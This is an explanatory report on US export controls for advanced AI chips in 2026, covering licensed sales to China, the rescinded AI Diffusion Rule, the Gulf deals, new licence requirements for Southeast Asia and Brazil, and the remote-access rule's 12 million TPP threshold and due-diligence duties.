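Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which account for 272,000 of the approved chips, are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. McGuire called it "astonishing" that such companies had received more than 30 percent of the total, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. But the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD only in June 2026, after the date of the BIS records, RedState reports. Of the four, only Tencent, listed since January 2025, was on the list when BIS approved the sales, and it accounted for 17 percent of the chips.

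The Pentagon publishes this list under section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021. It is separate from the Entity List, and listing does not by itself create a licence requirement for chips. Legally, it mainly restricts what the Pentagon buys. Since 30 June 2026 the department has been barred from new contracts with listed companies, and a ban on buying their products indirectly follows a year later.

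BIS could therefore license chips for Tencent without breaking the January rule, as long as it did not consider Tencent a military end user. The Pentagon's list can include companies that contribute to China's military-civil fusion policy, so a company may belong on it without meeting BIS's narrower definition of a military end user. Even so, BIS knew the Pentagon's view of Tencent when it approved the sales.

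### What reached China

The BIS records mark all these sales "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia says in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* that its approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". But Chinese policy was also holding up deliveries. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that David Sacks was already saying in January that China was "rejecting" the H200. By mid-May about ten Chinese companies had US clearance but none had received a chip, because, The Next Web reports, Beijing had told its technology companies to wait.

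TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) attributes the delay in shipments partly to Beijing's security concerns. Izvestia.kiev.ua's *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*, a Ukrainian-language summary of Reuters reporting, says Beijing limited H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India.

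Sales then picked up. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Assuming these were all H200s sold at $30,000 each, Nvidia sold about 80,000 that quarter, or 14 percent of the number BIS had approved by May. A 25 percent tariff on the full sale price would have raised $600 million.

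At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren said Nvidia had "sold nearly a million advanced chips to China", according to Hendrix's transcript. If she meant the House records, she treated approvals as sales and counted AMD's chips as Nvidia's. Her figure could also include earlier sales of other chips.

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. Nvidia's forecast included no further sales of them. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

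She made the announcement during the 11 days between news of Huang's resignation and his reinstatement. The halt appears to have continued after his return, since The Korea Times described it in early December and reported no resumption. The January rule does not prevent Nvidia from resuming sales under valid licences. Nvidia's decision does not stop AMD from selling to China. AMD had approval for 300,000 chips and has said only that it complies with US export law.

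## Which countries other than China need a licence, and why?

Companies in most countries can buy covered chips without a US licence. Those in about 45 countries, including China, need one, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The list extends beyond China because Chinese companies could otherwise get chips, or the use of them, in other countries.

The Biden administration planned to deal with this by rationing chips across most of the world. Rationing limits how many chips can be diverted from any one country, and keeps the largest AI data centres in the United States and close allies. But it also restricts many buyers who would never divert a chip, and some of them may turn to Huawei. The Trump administration prefers to sell widely to partners and require licences where it sees a particular risk. This works only if officials identify the risky places in time.

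### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the rule was meant to have the world's AI run "on American rails" without moving the technology's centre abroad.

The rule divided the world into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany, Britain and Taiwan, whose companies could buy chips for use within the tier almost freely. The bottom tier was the D:5 countries and Macau, for which BIS would normally refuse licences. The middle tier was every other country, including Poland, Switzerland, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

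Each middle-tier country had a default cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its cap by signing a technology security agreement with Washington. A customer could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, and these small orders did not count against the cap. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) equates this limit to the White House's figure of roughly 1,700 advanced chips.

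Companies that wanted more could apply for approval as data centre operators. An approved company from the top tier could build in most of the world if it kept at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside them. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could put up to 250,000 in the middle tier, including up to 70,000 in Malaysia. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. An approved company from the middle tier had a separate allowance in each country, rising to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

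The rule also covered model weights, though BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) says this control applied only to certain closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The threshold was 10^26 training operations, more than almost any model had used at the time.

Nvidia complained about bureaucracy, while partner governments objected to the tiers they were placed in. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, and the European Commission said the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and allies as background to the rule's abandonment.

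The White House argued that the rule streamlined licensing for large and small orders. Alan Estevez, then head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in the bureau's announcement that it would ensure the "responsible diffusion" of advanced AI. The streamlining argument was strongest for countries where chip imports already required licences, such as the UAE. Imports to Poland had not required one. A Polish university could still have bought a few hundred chips without a licence, but a Polish company planning a very large data centre would have faced a new limit.

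The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. BIS also adopted the allies' complaint, saying the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", as quoted by Kharon, a sanctions and trade risk research company. BIS never enforced the caps, so there is no evidence of whether they would have reduced smuggling or driven customers to Huawei.

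The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The November 2026 rule removed the tiers and caps, the exception for small orders, the data centre approvals and the control on model weights. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS kept a licence exception for advanced chip manufacturing and also kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, so foreign-made chips can still come under the EAR wherever they are sent.

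### Deals with the Gulf, and whole systems for export

Instead of setting caps, the Trump administration negotiated with individual governments. It agreed an AI cooperation framework with the UAE in May 2025. In return for chips, the UAE reaffirmed a commitment to match investment in its own AI infrastructure with investment in US AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026).

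That November the Commerce Department authorised exports to two AI companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Aliyeva (2025), in *US approves semiconductor sales to UAE and Saudi Arabia*, reports a limit equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If these were B300s, they would total about 1.9 billion TPP, more than twice the Diffusion Rule's default three-year cap for a middle-tier country. Commerce required both companies to meet security and reporting conditions.

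The UAE then got a standing arrangement. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), certain recipients there have been able to receive covered chips without a licence since 10 July 2026:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its affiliate Core42, until 6 April 2027. BIS expects them to become US companies by then or apply again.
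- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser. BIS considers the company's ability to comply, its record and US interests. The ultimate consignee (the final recipient of the goods) and every end user must be on the list, so G42 can't use its status to buy chips for an unlisted Emirati company. Saudi Arabia has no such list, and Humain still needs licences.

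The administration has a separate programme for selling complete AI systems abroad, which President Trump ordered in July 2025 in *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. Groups of companies propose packages that include chips, data storage, models, security and applications. They must name the countries they want to sell to and say who will build, own and operate the data centres. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help.

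A buyer therefore gets a package that American companies have assembled, perhaps with cheaper finance. The order requires the packages to comply with export controls, so the chips in a package for Malaysia need the same licence as any others.

### Did the November rule tighten the controls on the UAE?

Holland & Knight lists the UAE among the places with a new licence requirement, but Legal 500 says the November rule preserved the treatment the UAE received in July. The text of the July rule largely resolves this disagreement.

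Until July the UAE was in Country Group D:4, which is for countries that BIS treats as missile-technology concerns, and covered chips going there needed a licence. BIS then moved it to Group A:5, which is for trusted partners. Countries in A:5 are normally exempt from the chip licence requirement, so BIS had to deliberately keep the requirement for the UAE.

BIS named the UAE in the regulation for the weaker chips in 3A090.b. Akin's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A* notes that BIS did not do so for the stronger chips in 3A090.a. The Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement for those stronger chips was still in the regulations, and BIS announced that it would keep enforcing that requirement for the UAE, except for approved recipients.

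When BIS deleted the worldwide licence requirement in November, it had to name the UAE in the requirement for stronger chips too. Otherwise, an unapproved Emirati company would have needed a licence for a weaker chip but not for a stronger one such as the B300. According to A&O Shearman, the new wording applies only where the July rule would already have required a licence.

The new provision continues an existing obligation. An unlisted company in Dubai needed a licence in August and still needs one, with a presumption of approval. Listed recipients still face no licence requirement based on their location, but the change to the control on renting out computing power affects them because being on the list does not override end-use controls.

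### Five more countries

Since 19 November 2026, sellers have also needed a licence to send covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" to companies and countries that could not get the chips lawfully.

The evidence is strongest for Southeast Asia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as BIS tightened the controls on China, according to National Law Review. Many of those chips may have been for data centres that rented computing power to Chinese customers, which many lawyers thought was legal, so the imports alone don't show smuggling. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, says in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that most reported cases of chips or computing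 power reaching Chinese companies in the last two years went through the region. Cases in Southeast Asia would not explain why Brazil was chosen.

BIS reviews these applications case by case. It considers whether the sale would harm US security or foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. Even a careful buyer may therefore have a lower chance of approval if its government has weak export controls or enforcement. Goods already in transit on 19 November can still arrive under the old terms if the shipment is complete within 30 days.

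The requirement does not apply if the exporter files monthly reports and the ultimate consignee or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* gives Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft as examples of such companies. The "or" between consignee and end user makes this looser than the UAE list, where every end user has to qualify. The literal wording could cover chips that an American company receives for a local user, though a cautious seller would check with BIS before relying on that.

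The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also warns that it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It threatens them with import restrictions and a less favourable status under US export controls, and says it may add the foreign companies involved to the Entity List.

The table shows the requirements that depend on the chips' destination. In every country, sellers must also check for restricted companies and data centres that serve them.

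| Destination | Licence needed? | Review policy | Exempt recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups D:1 and D:4, outside D:5 and Macau (for example, Saudi Arabia) | Yes, unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6 | Presumption of approval | No general exemption |
| UAE | Yes | Presumption of approval | Government agencies and listed companies |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes | Case by case | US-headquartered companies, with monthly reports |
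| Most other countries (for example, Germany) | No | None | Not applicable |

On paper, a Saudi buyer now has better prospects than a Singaporean one. The rules for American companies also vary by country. Anthropic was not on the July list for the UAE, so it would have needed a licence to receive chips in Abu Dhabi, but it could receive them in Singapore without one if the seller filed the reports.

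### The same order from two buyers in Johor

Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, is a regional hub for data centres. Suppose two companies there each order 60 servers, with eight B300s in each server. The 480 chips in each order have an aggregate TPP of 25.9 million.

One buyer is the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company, which will own the servers and run them in its own data centre. Its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, so the seller can ship without a licence under the five-country rule and include the shipment in its monthly report. If the subsidiary later sells ten of the servers to a Malaysian company, that is an in-country transfer, and the exclusion does not cover it because the new owner is not American.

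The other buyer has its headquarters in Kuala Lumpur and serves only Malaysian banks. It needs a licence before it can receive even one server. The application should describe the buyer and its customers thoroughly, but the buyer can do little to change BIS's opinion of Malaysia's export controls. Hendrichs expects months of delay for new projects, though he was speaking of companies with Chinese links. He adds that lenders will wait if an operator cannot tell them when the chips will arrive.

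A Japanese operator in Johor would also need a licence, like the Malaysian one, even though it could buy the same servers for Osaka without one. Under the Diffusion Rule, neither company would have needed a licence if it made no other purchases that year, because each order is just under the old limit of 26.9 million TPP.

The Malaysian company could rent the computing power from the American one instead. The rule therefore favours American cloud companies, which fits the administration's aim of spreading American technology but makes it harder for local companies to own the machines. Either operator may also need a licence if it rents out more than 12 million TPP (the capacity of 28 of these servers) to restricted companies.

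### How the governments have responded

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 17 November that his government could help the US check companies there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use it to get around them. The same day, its digital minister, Josephine Teo, met BIS head Jeffrey Kessler, and they agreed to work on arrangements for trusted users.

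Wong also disputed what the sales figures imply. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but only about 1 percent of the chips were in use there, because most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. The gap is therefore poor evidence of smuggling. But checks inside Singapore have limits as well. US officials carried out one at Megaspeed in June 2025, and the company was still suspected of diverting chips more than a year later.

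Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to comply. A week later, the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said talks with Washington were under way and added, "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The government has also promised to tell operators not to host or serve US-blacklisted companies.

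The rule matters a lot to Malaysia because data centre and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the rule could take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027 at worst, if data centres suffer six months of disruption and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. Investors reacted more sharply. IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation* reports that shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to data centre construction fell nearly 20 percent on 17 November.

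The governments of Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil do not appear to have given a detailed public response by early December. China's foreign ministry called the restrictions economic coercion and promised "necessary measures". Okun and Viterale, in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, warn that companies could break one country's rules by obeying the other's. They quote Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who sums up the American message to the region as "you can't have Chinese customers, period". The rule itself lets a data centre serve Chinese customers up to the 12 million TPP threshold and apply for a licence to go beyond it, though cautious companies may turn away Chinese customers altogether.

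## When does renting out computing power need a licence?

Before November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy the best Nvidia chips often rented time on them in other companies' data centres abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026. Training the most advanced models takes large clusters of chips, and ChinaTalk estimates that China rented 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about a third of the computing power it could use for this training. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative, and in April it estimated the overall rented share at more than a third.

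The November 2026 rule restricts rentals of computing power by controlling the chips. Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer covered chips if it knows they are going to a data centre abroad that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. BIS calls this "a logical extension of existing controls", since sellers already needed a licence to supply the chips to a restricted company anywhere in the world.

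### The parts of the test

The section applies to covered chips and the associated software and technology, but not to high-bandwidth memory sold on its own (3A090.c). It apparently also excludes chips that score too low for 3A090, so H20s would not count towards a data centre's total. Building an H100 into a foreign-made server does not avoid the licence requirement. The EAR normally exempt foreign goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that resellers who know of the restricted use cannot rely on that exemption.

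The data centre can be in any foreign country, including close allies such as Germany and Japan. Only the computing power that restricted companies can use counts toward the 12 million, whatever the size of the site. A data centre with 1,000 H100s is over the threshold if it rents 800 of them to a Chinese company, while one with 100,000 H100s and no restricted customers is unaffected. TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not appear to depend on how long the rental lasts.

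For licensing, the customers that matter are restricted companies, and most of the concern is about Chinese ones. But Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in Group D:5, including Iraq and Lebanon, so a Lebanese bank is restricted in the same way as Alibaba. Other law firms count 22 countries, so an operator with customers in the smaller countries should check the regulation itself.

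Finally, the company sending the chips must have "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the data centre provides or will provide this much access. BIS presumes knowledge if the data centre will not or cannot supply enough information about its customers and the company goes ahead without resolving the doubt. BIS can also notify a company that a particular sale needs a licence, as it did with Nvidia and the H20.

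BIS decides applications case by case. On paper this is more lenient than the presumption of denial that most sales of the same chips to restricted companies face. ChinaTalk notes that BIS has not said what factors it will consider, though it expects about 100 more applications a year. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned all the applications without acting on them. That precedent is discouraging, but it involved purchases, so it is an imperfect guide to how BIS will treat rentals.

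### How much hardware is 12 million TPP?

BIS gives the threshold only in TPP. National Law Review converted it into common products:

| Hardware | TPP of each | Most that stay within the threshold | Number that exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 758 |
| Server with eight H100s | 126,656 | 94 | 95 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 | 574 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 334 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 4 | 5 |
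| B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 223 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 3 | 4 |

The 758th H100 brings the total to 12,000,656 TPP, just over the 12 million threshold. Four GB200 racks come to about 10.4 million TPP, and a fifth brings the total to almost 13 million.

An operator can also cross the threshold by upgrading its chips. Suppose a data centre in Osaka rents 400 H100s, which total about 6.3 million TPP, to a Chinese game studio. If it replaces them with 400 B200s for the same customer, the total rises to 14.4 million, and a seller who knows about the arrangement needs a licence to supply the B200s.

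The new threshold is about 45 percent of the AI Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance for small orders. That allowance counted the chips a buyer received in a year, whereas the new threshold counts the computing power restricted companies can use, however long ago the chips arrived. An operator that bought 3,000 H100s in one year to serve German hospitals would have exceeded the old allowance but would be far below the new threshold. If it had instead bought 800 and rented them all to a Chinese company, it would have been within the old allowance but would be over the new threshold.

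### Two sites with 500 chips each

To stop operators from staying under 12 million by spreading their Chinese customers across several buildings, BIS adds up the access provided across "linked data centres". These are separate sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". The connection can be an ordinary network link, so sites hundreds of kilometres apart can qualify.

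An operator might rent 500 H100s to Chinese customers from a data centre in Tokyo and another 500 from one in Osaka. Each site would provide 7,916,000 TPP, well under the threshold, but together they would provide 15,832,000, about a third over it.

If the operator runs the sites as one service, so that a customer's job can move to Osaka when Tokyo is busy, the sites are almost certainly linked. The operator then needs a licence to keep serving all of these customers, or it can take 243 chips away from them and stay at 757. If the sites have a common owner but share no computing work or data, each should count separately, and neither site needs a licence.

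Many real networks fall between these cases. For example, two sites might back up each other's customer data but never share computing work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say the definition requires shared resources, balanced workloads and replicated data, while Katten list the same three items with "or" between them. A cautious operator would assume that any one of them might be enough. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators consider separating the computing power that serves restricted companies from the rest.

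The number of customers also matters. If a single Chinese company rents all 1,000 chips at linked sites, the operator is clearly over the threshold. If one company rents the 500 in Tokyo and an unrelated one rents the 500 in Osaka, the operator is over only if it has to add the two together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concludes that the rule does not clearly resolve this. BIS's wording supports both readings, since its summary of the rule refers to computing power supplied to "companies" and its explanation a few pages later refers to "an entity". Adding unrelated customers together seems excessive if the worry is that one of them will train a powerful model, but counting them separately would let a company rent through several affiliates whose connection is hard to prove. Until BIS clarifies the point, the safer course is to add together the computing power supplied to all restricted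 customers.

The threshold could also miss a large rental split among several operators. It applies to a single data centre or a linked group of them, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators without taking any of them over 12 million. Connecting the 3,500 chips for a single training run might make the sites a linked group, but the operators might not know about each other.

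### Middlemen and customers that train models

A Chinese company's use counts even if someone else signs the rental contract. The section covers access provided "to or for" a restricted company, including access through an intermediary (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). If a reseller in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s in Frankfurt and lets a firm in Shenzhen use them, the Frankfurt data centre is over the threshold.

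BIS also applies this test when no restricted company uses the chips. According to its explanation, quoted by Holland & Knight, the test covers customers outside the D:5 countries that are training models for a D:5 company, participating in that training, or "providing SI models to a D:5 company". Suppose a Dutch software firm rents the 1,000 chips in Frankfurt to train a translation model for a retailer in Shanghai. The retailer never logs in, but it receives the model, which is what BIS wants to control.

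Providing a model is the broadest of these cases. Taken literally, it could cover a firm that trained a model for its own use and later licensed it to a Chinese customer. Data centre operators have seldom had reason to ask who buys their customers' products, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects some to renegotiate contracts to find out. The knowledge requirement somewhat limits the risk.

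### The exclusion for recommender systems

A data centre can exceed 12 million TPP without a licence if the restricted companies use the computing power only for commercial recommender systems. According to WilmerHale, BIS defines these as tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A tool that suggests shoes in an online shop qualifies, but one that writes the shoes' descriptions does not. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that the exclusion does not cover systems that incorporate generative models.

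The exclusion applies only if the supplier files a report with BIS that identifies the customer, the aggregate TPP provided and the checks the supplier carried out. The use must also be exclusive, so a cluster that ranks videos during the day and trains a chatbot at night would not qualify.

That condition is hard to check from outside, since the same chips can do both jobs. It could matter a great deal in Johor, where DayOne runs the two largest data centres that ChinaTalk links to Chinese tenants. DayOne gets 69 percent of its revenue from an unnamed technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which has both a huge recommender system and its own generative models. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the exclusion could become a very large loophole if BIS accepts broad claims about what such a customer does with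 its chips. Much of the computing power the rule was meant to restrict could then remain available.

The rule also seems inconsistent. Katten point out that in the preamble BIS allows operators serving recommender systems to continue for 90 days but then requires a licence, which would make the exclusion of little use to existing operators. Katten advise companies to confirm that the exclusion is available before relying on it.

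### Why chips already installed can need a licence

BIS treats a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as an in-country transfer, even if the chips stay in the same rack under the same owner. If it controlled only shipments, a data centre could easily evade the control by buying chips to serve German customers and renting them to Chinese customers after delivery.

For example, a data centre in Frankfurt rents 600 H100s, with a combined TPP of about 9.5 million, to a Chinese carmaker without needing a licence. A second Chinese company then asks to rent 200 more. If BIS counts the two customers together, the new contract would bring the total to about 12.7 million, and the operator would need a licence before starting the service. Nvidia and the company that sold the servers may have ended their involvement years earlier.

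The duty falls on whoever has the chips at the time, including an operator that bought them second-hand and had no part in importing them. So that operators know this, BIS requires suppliers that ship without a licence to tell the recipient in writing that such a change will need authorisation.

The total can also change without the operator deciding anything. If a Chinese group buys a German firm that already rents 300 chips in Frankfurt, the firm becomes a restricted company. An operator that checks ownership only when it signs a contract could miss the change in ownership.

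### The deadlines

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and new arrangements above the threshold have needed a licence since then. Data centres that were already supplying restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one if they want to continue. An application still pending on that date does not let them continue. ChinaTalk describes BIS as remarkably slow and says its processing times have risen sharply in recent years, so some operators may have to suspend service to Chinese customers even if BIS eventually approves their applications.

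It is unclear which operators this deadline covers. BIS applies it to those supplying a "significant volume" of computing power but gives no figure. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) takes the phrase to mean more than 12 million TPP, and WilmerHale think BIS probably intended that. This is the most natural reading, because BIS uses the same word to describe the main test. But an operator renting 700 H100s to a Chinese company, just under the threshold, could not cite a definition if BIS disagreed.

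BIS is also vague about what happens to operators that miss the deadline. It says they will "face future export restrictions", which suggests that they would have trouble buying more chips. WilmerHale observe that BIS does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. BIS also maintains that an older rule already covered some of these rentals, so an operator that applies may draw attention to its past conduct.

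Companies can use their comments on the rule to ask BIS to settle such questions. Morrison Foerster gives the comment deadline as 19 January 2027, while Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives 18 January. Sixty days from publication is 18 January, a federal holiday, which probably explains the later date.

### Is the threshold too low?

WilmerHale call the threshold "notably low". Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at a little over 10 kilowatts, so the 95 servers needed to exceed the threshold use only about 1 megawatt. In guidance from May 2025, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts.

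BIS says it wants to deny restricted companies computing power they could use for "training or running" advanced models. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same computing power as H100s. A cluster of 757 H100s, the most the threshold allows, could do the same training in about five months. The threshold is low compared with what leading developers now use, but a company just under it can still train a capable model. ChinaTalk adds that the threshold is low enough to cover large clusters that only run models for customers.

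A higher threshold would have exempted many small operators and might still have covered most of the computing power. About 94 percent of the capacity that Epoch AI tracks at overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three data centres in Johor, each with far more computing power than 758 H100s. But Epoch mainly tracks large sites, so its data are a poor guide to how much Chinese companies rent in small amounts. A higher threshold would also have made it easier to rent a large total without a licence by using several unrelated providers.

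### American data centres at home and abroad

Section 744.24 has no exemption for American cloud companies' data centres abroad, even though these companies are exempt from the licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries if the seller reports the shipments. This makes sense if the country requirement is about who might divert the chips and section 744.24 is about who uses them. American ownership makes smuggling less likely, but a Chinese company gets the same computing power from an American cloud company as from a Malaysian one. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle had agreed to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent for five years, but cancelled in early November after US officials raised concerns. If those chips were as powerful as H100s, the lease would have been more than 130 times the threshold, and an exemption for American companies would have allowed it.

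That reasoning is harder to reconcile with the treatment of data centres inside the United States. BIS writes in its preamble that the control covers data centres "wherever located", but chips in Virginia have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 B300s there without anyone needing a licence under this section, while 223 of the same chips in Frankfurt would exceed the threshold.

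The gap exists because of how BIS designed the control. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power is not itself subject to the EAR, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS therefore attached the new restriction to the movement and use of chips abroad, and even its authority to do that is disputed.

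BIS said in its press release that it wanted to prevent companies from getting around the existing controls through data centres "in third countries", a narrower aim than stopping all rentals. Officials can also inspect or shut down a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Johor. But a model trained in Virginia is just as useful to the Chinese military, and ChinaTalk asks whether Chinese developers will now start renting there on a large scale. ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify the position.

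## What must chip sellers and foundries find out about their customers?

Whether a sale to a data centre needs a licence depends on what the seller knows about the people renting the computing power, but sellers of chips or servers often have no contact with them. BIS has therefore described what sellers must ask and what happens if nobody answers. Foundries know how they made a chip, but they may not know how powerful the finished product will be or who will get it.

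### From the buyer to the buyer's customers

Before November 2023, sellers mainly checked the destination, the Entity List and the intended use. BIS then began to require licences for sales to restricted companies in any country, so sellers also had to find out where the buyer and its ultimate parent were headquartered.

The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the stronger chips, into a worldwide licence requirement that BIS then declined to enforce. Companies asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS replied that it was still enforcing the older one, according to *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*, an alert from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

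In May 2025 BIS also told sellers to consider whom their data-centre customers serve. Under its policy statement, supplying a data centre that trains AI models for restricted companies is a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). For example, a server maker whose customer trained models for a Chinese retailer had reason to ask more questions, but could still go ahead if the answers ruled out those uses.

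BIS also published red flags for diversion that month. One is a customer that had never received advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began. Another is a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers. These add to the general warning signs in BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, such as a buyer that won't discuss how it will use the goods, turns down routine installation or lists a freight forwarder as the final destination.

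The same guidance pointed exporters to data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for nearly 1,000 servers with eight H100s each, before allowing for cooling. Power supply is worth checking because it is hard to fake. If a company orders 500 of these servers for a building with a one-megawatt supply, it can run fewer than a fifth of them there, and the seller should ask where the rest are going. The other checks still apply to smaller sites.

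A red flag does not prohibit a sale, but the seller has to investigate it. If the seller cannot resolve the doubt, it should ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) warns that BIS could treat a company's failure to update its procedures for the new red flags as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case.

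### Note 3

The November 2026 rule made this concern with the buyer's customers a specific duty, set out in Note 3 to section 744.24(a)(1), the control on data centres that rent out computing power. To show that it lacks knowledge of a restricted use, the seller must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its own customers and be able to give that information to BIS. National Law Review calls this due diligence "two layers deep".

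The seller does not have to investigate every tenant itself, so the screening depends heavily on how carefully and honestly the operator does it. A dishonest operator could provide records that appear to be in order, but the seller would still have to act on anything that contradicted them, such as a tenant's billing address in Shenzhen.

The checks must cover whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau has "direct or indirect ownership or control" of a customer. The wording that National Law Review quotes sets no minimum shareholding, so the check is broader than the licence requirement, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The firm should record a Chinese fund's 10 percent stake in a German customer, for example, though that stake would not normally make the customer a restricted company.

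BIS asks because companies might avoid the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". For example, a Shenzhen company could sell most of its Singapore cloud business to the managers but keep the right to appoint the board. A supplier that checked only ownership would not discover that the Shenzhen company still had this control.

If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a restricted use. This applies even if the operator is withholding information only because it promised its tenants confidentiality. The seller can rebut the presumption only by resolving the red flag before shipping. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that existing contracts may not give operators the information they now need. Katten include companies that finance data centres among those the rule may affect, so a lender may want to see the same information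 before it pays for the servers.

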